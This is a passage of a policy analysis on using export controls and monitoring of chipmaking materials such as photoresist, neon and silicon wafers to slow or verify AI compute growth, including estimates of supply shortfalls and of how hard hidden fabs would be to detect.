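AI chips are easy to detect in large numbers. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling and networking. Fabs are also hard to hide. Ansari judges that new fabs can be monitored with today's technology, and that fab inspections need some research but no fundamentally new tools. Materials are easier to hide because they travel in bottles and drums. By the rough guesses made earlier, a year's supply of resist for China's whole AI processor industry would fit in one shipping container.

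Chip materials would be harder for inspectors to track than nuclear materials. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Inspectors would need a laboratory to distinguish photoresist from ordinary organic liquids.

One strength of material controls is exclusion, the ability to cut off access. The owner of a chip can disconnect it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. A firm that sells machines can refuse to deliver more, but those it has already delivered may run for many years. A seller of resist can't take back what it has delivered, but resist spoils, so the buyer needs more within months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI chips, which are hard to stockpile because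 newer generations soon surpass them. Neon doesn't spoil, so a determined government could stockpile it.

Computing power is harder to measure through materials than through chips or machines. A chip's specification gives its operations per second, and a machine's gives its wafers per hour. A chemical's weight doesn't show how much compute it will help produce, because the same litre of DUV resist can coat wafers for phones or for AI processors. Recorded weights can also be unreliable, as the mismatch between South Korean and Japanese records of returned hydrogen fluoride showed.

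The supply of some chip materials is concentrated enough to control. Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Chip materials range from four main makers of EUV resist to about 35 wafer factories, so they are about as concentrated as the nuclear goods that governments already control. The difficulty is tracking the materials after they are sold and targeting restrictions at AI.

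### Phones and cars run short first

American export rules single out AI chips by performance, so makers of gaming computers and cars can still buy processors. A restriction on resist or neon can't single out AI chips this way. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips for data centres were under 1 percent of all high-end chips made in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. AI's share of advanced wafers must be much larger by now, because those figures are old and count chips, and one AI processor takes up far more of a wafer than a phone chip.

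Suppose AI chips use a share s of a material, fabs always serve these profitable chips first, and a government cuts supply by a fraction c. AI output falls only if c is greater than 1 − s, and then the fraction lost is:

AI output lost = [c − (1 − s)] / s

Suppose AI chips use 30 percent of a material and AI chipmakers are supplied first when it runs short. A 70 percent cut would then leave AI chip output unchanged but give other customers nothing, and a 90 percent cut would reduce AI output by two-thirds. If AI's share were 60 percent, AI output would start to fall once the cut passed 40 percent, and a 90 percent cut would reduce it by 83 percent. Material controls therefore become better suited to AI as it takes over more of the advanced fabs. At either share, though, a government would wreck the supply of advanced phone and car chips before it had much effect on data centres.

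### What a six-month halt would do

A cut in materials affects only chips that fabs have yet to finish. The processors already in data centres keep running, apart from the few that fail. If installed compute would have grown by a fraction g each month, and no new chips arrive for m months, the shortfall at the end is:

shortfall = 1 − (1 + g)^(−m)

If installed compute grows 5 percent a month, it doubles in about 14 months. A six-month halt in new chips would then leave it about 25 percent below where it would otherwise have been (1.05^(−6) ≈ 0.746), but would not remove any existing processors.

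The shortfall after a six-month halt depends heavily on how fast the installed stock of computing power would otherwise have grown. At 3 percent a month, the shortfall is 16 percent. If the stock would have doubled in six months, the shortfall is 50 percent. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, but the installed stock may well have grown more slowly, since training compute rose partly because developers spent more on each run.

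If the fabs resume at the output they would have reached without the halt, the 25 percent gap shrinks to 14 percent a year later, because the missing chips are a smaller share of a larger stock. If the halt also delays the building of new capacity by six months, the gap stays at 25 percent.

New chips would also keep reaching data centres for months after materials were cut off. Suppose fabs hold three months of stock, a wafer spends three months in the fab, packaging and testing take a month, and delivery and installation take another. If resist were cut off, chips would keep arriving for about five months. Fabs print every layer with resist, so nearly all unfinished wafers would stop where they were when it ran out. If bare wafers were cut off, chips would keep arriving for eight months, because the fab could finish every wafer it had already started.

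A ban on new machines takes longer still, because it leaves existing fabs running and only stops their output from growing. The last row of the table assumes that a new machine takes a year to add to the number of installed chips, and that output can't grow without new machines. All four rows assume complete worldwide supply bans, 5 percent monthly growth and no replacement source for two years.

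| What governments cut off | Shortfall after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | 22% | 42% | 67% |
| Photoresist | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| Bare silicon wafers | None | 18% | 54% |
| New chipmaking machines | None | None | 11% |

Controls on resist would be much more effective than controls on machines, though most proposals rank them differently. Over two years, a total resist ban would be nearly as effective as a ban on the chips themselves. This assumes that buyers can't replace what they lose, which is reasonable for EUV resist but unrealistic for gases, since buyers were able to replace lost supplies of neon and helium.

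Slowing the supply of chips doesn't necessarily slow AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the bottom of that range, developers would make up for a 25 percent shortfall in compute in a little over three months. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a halt in supply might slow that progress too, but nobody knows by how much.

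### Denying chips to a rival

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. Members would sell advanced AI chips only to states that followed agreed safety rules, and an international agency would check compliance. According to Belfield, cooperation from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough.

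A coalition to control materials would need more members, because Germany makes wafers and deposition gases, Belgium makes EUV resist, and Qatar and China sell gases. Governments could reduce the number of members by restricting only the materials that Japan dominates, but Japan would still need partners because its firms also have plants abroad.

Withholding materials also works only against a state that has its own advanced fabs, so in practice the policy would be aimed at China. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent any limit on their chip imports. A ban on selling them photoresist would make no difference, because they buy finished AI chips.

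Material controls would add to chip controls rather than replace them. Sastry and colleagues list the ways around a chip ban: smuggling, buying chips just below the threshold, and renting computing power from cloud companies abroad. A material ban prevents none of these, because it reduces only the chips a rival makes domestically. It matters most when the chip ban works well and domestic production is the rival's main source of computing power.

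If material controls failed to govern frontier AI, the most likely reason would be that enough material still got through for AI chips while phone and car makers went short, which is also a risk of a resist ban on China. A country held back by a ban falls behind because its competitors keep buying newer chips. A worldwide halt lacks this effect because everyone is left with the same old chips.

### Backing an international pause

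Under the pause Barnett describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and ensure that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and check one another's compliance. Barnett thinks an agreement between the United States and China could form the core, with each bringing in its allies.

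Fabs could keep making chips under this plan. Slowing production would matter if governments didn't trust the monitoring or wanted time to build it.

Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways to slow the supply of compute. A quota would cap the number of AI chips made each year, but it would raise prices, hurt the buyers who can least afford them, discourage investment in fabs and turn chipmakers against the policy. It also wouldn't let the government choose who got the remaining chips. A "compute reserve" would avoid some of these problems. Governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market price and release them gradually, perhaps reviewing the pace every six months.

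In the example above, a reserve that held back half of all new chips for six months would leave about 13 percent less compute in general use. The government could release the held chips later and, in the meantime, use them for work it considered safe. A reserve would be expensive, its chips would lose value as they aged, and whoever ran it would hold enormous power over the industry. But if a lack of resist kept fabs from making the chips, the government would have none to release or use.

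Limiting materials would amount to a clumsy quota, with the same drawbacks, and would also cut the supply of non-AI chips. Compliance would be harder to verify too. Ansari reports that satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab has shut down, whereas inspectors have no comparable way to confirm that a supplier has stopped shipping a few drums of chemicals. If the countries that host the fabs agree to a pause, they can limit the fabs directly.

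Material controls would become useful only if a host country refused or cheated. Barnett argues that a pause needs credible consequences for violators, including military force in extreme cases. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Withholding resist is much milder and can be reversed, so it would give governments a response between a diplomatic protest and an attack.

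A materials cut-off would probably come too late to stop any one project. Under the assumptions above, chips would keep arriving for five months after a resist ban, and the violator's existing cluster would keep running. A frontier training run takes months, so the developer could finish it before new chips stopped arriving. Barnett expects that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 processors could run on a few, and that nobody could prove that every copy of it was gone. A cut-off could still punish the violator and slow its next project. During a pause, it would be useful mostly as a threat, and a government with large stocks of material would have less reason to fear it.

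Cooperation could also fail on the suppliers' side. During a pause, demand for AI chips would be intense and smuggled material would sell for very high prices. Japan's resist makers would lose sales to every fab in the world, not just to China's, and would want compensation.

### Looking for secret fabs

Baker suggests using materials to detect secret chipmaking, which would not require cutting off supply. The suggestion is part of an example of how inspectors might keep count of the world's AI chips, which Baker presents as an illustration rather than a recommendation. In the example, a declared fab could under-report its output or hide extra machines, or a state could build a secret fab. Baker proposes that in each case inspectors could look for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. Sastry and colleagues mention the idea in a footnote, citing Baker. Neither works out how effective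 this would be.

Inspectors would struggle to detect a hidden fab from quantities of materials alone. Suppose a country's declared fabs process 300,000 wafers a month, and a hidden fab gets nine working processors from each wafer, as in the earlier guesses for China. The hidden fab would need only about 930 wafers a month, or 0.3 percent of the declared total, to make 100,000 processors in a year, the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Declared fabs' use of resist must vary by more than that from month to month, because they spill, scrap and redo work. If the inspectors' figures were off by 3 percent, the country could hide about ten such fabs.

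Inspectors would do better to track materials that only advanced fabs buy. If 30,000 of the 300,000 wafers used the finest resists, the hidden fab would use about 3 percent of those resists, which careful bookkeeping might detect. EUV resist and EUV mask blanks would be better still, because they have almost no use outside EUV lithography. But a state without EUV machines would use DUV lithography, as China does, and DUV resist has many ordinary buyers.

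Who is buying would often be more informative than how much they buy. Even a small order for etching gas is suspicious if the buyer has no known fab. Baker gives an example from nuclear inspections. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral useful for radiation shielding. Syria said it was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that international inspectors later judged was very likely a reactor. The purchases supported a conclusion that others had already reached, but they hadn't led anyone to the site.

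That fits the wider nuclear record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared facilities. Its investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly with tips from intelligence services, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Its older inspection system concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed the others. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system, in which inspectors can demand to see almost any location. However, few states had accepted that system at the time of these investigations, so the record is little evidence of how it would cope with a determined cheat.

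Monitoring purchases would require suppliers in Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States to share order books that they now treat as trade secrets. Their governments would have to combine the data, intelligence services would have to pass on what they knew, and the country under suspicion would have to let inspectors in. Suppliers would have much less reason to resist monitoring than a ban, because they would lose no sales.

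Monitoring material sales would fail to detect a hidden fab that bought from suppliers outside the scheme. A country with its own resist industry could supply a secret fab without ordering from abroad. It could also stockpile gases before the agreement began or route materials through a declared fab. Denying materials conflicts with monitoring their use. As long as Chinese fabs buy from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, Japan can know roughly how much resist China uses and who uses it. When a ban drives a fab to a Chinese supplier, Japan loses that information, and a later agreement would have to ask Beijing for it.

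### Should governments keep the supply chain concentrated?

Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. Inspectors would have few fabs to watch, and tracking new chips as they leave the factory is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Barnett thinks any spread of production would be difficult to reverse. The paper recommends export controls on chipmaking machines and says governments should at least limit those exports to places likely to accept inspections. It names EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory as concentrated inputs, but no chemicals.

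Hendrycks and colleagues share part of this view. They compare AI chips to the fissile material in a bomb and want governments to know where every high-end chip is. But they also want the United States to make its own AI chips, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. That would mean building more fabs, though in a country Barnett would presumably trust with them.

One objection is that controls destroy the concentration of supply they depend on. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting a country off gives it a stronger reason to build its own complete supply chain, and that outsiders could then no longer use compute to influence it. They also note that commentators disagreed about the American chip controls of 2022. Some thought the United States had acted too early and should have kept China dependent, while others replied that China had been working towards independence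 long before the controls. Belfield similarly argues that China already had an incentive to become self-sufficient, and that as of 2024 it was "years if not decades away" from doing so.

The history of materials controls partly supports both sides. After Japan restricted exports in 2019, South Korea soon replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride but made little progress in replacing Japanese EUV resist. Controls seem to speed up replacement most for materials that are easy to replace, which gave the supplier little lasting leverage anyway. Suppliers of harder-to-replace materials keep their leverage longer, but still only for a limited number of years.

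Those years may run out before governments are ready to use them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that meters a chip's use, then four more years to get enough of it into data centres, for a total of five and a half to eight years. South Korea's newcomers in EUV resist and mask blanks have needed roughly three to six years. If a government cut off materials today to gain a temporary advantage, its target could have replaced them by the time an inspection system was ready. Ansari also warns more generally that chip export controls will weaken as manufacturing spreads.

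Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to restrain AI development. Most of the measures Barnett has in mind, such as tracking chips and controlling machines, don't require cutting off chemicals, so a government could adopt them while still allowing resist sales.

Governments can also diversify some materials without giving up much control. When POSCO began to collect neon at Gwangyang, it added a source of neon without adding any advanced fabs. A second helium supplier or a larger stock of gallium likewise makes chip production more secure without making it harder to monitor. The case for new resist makers is less clear and depends on where they are. A plant in South Korea puts the supply in a country that would probably join an inspection agreement, which is the test Barnett applies to machines. A Chinese resist industry would leave China's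 fabs less exposed to pressure and harder for outsiders to count.
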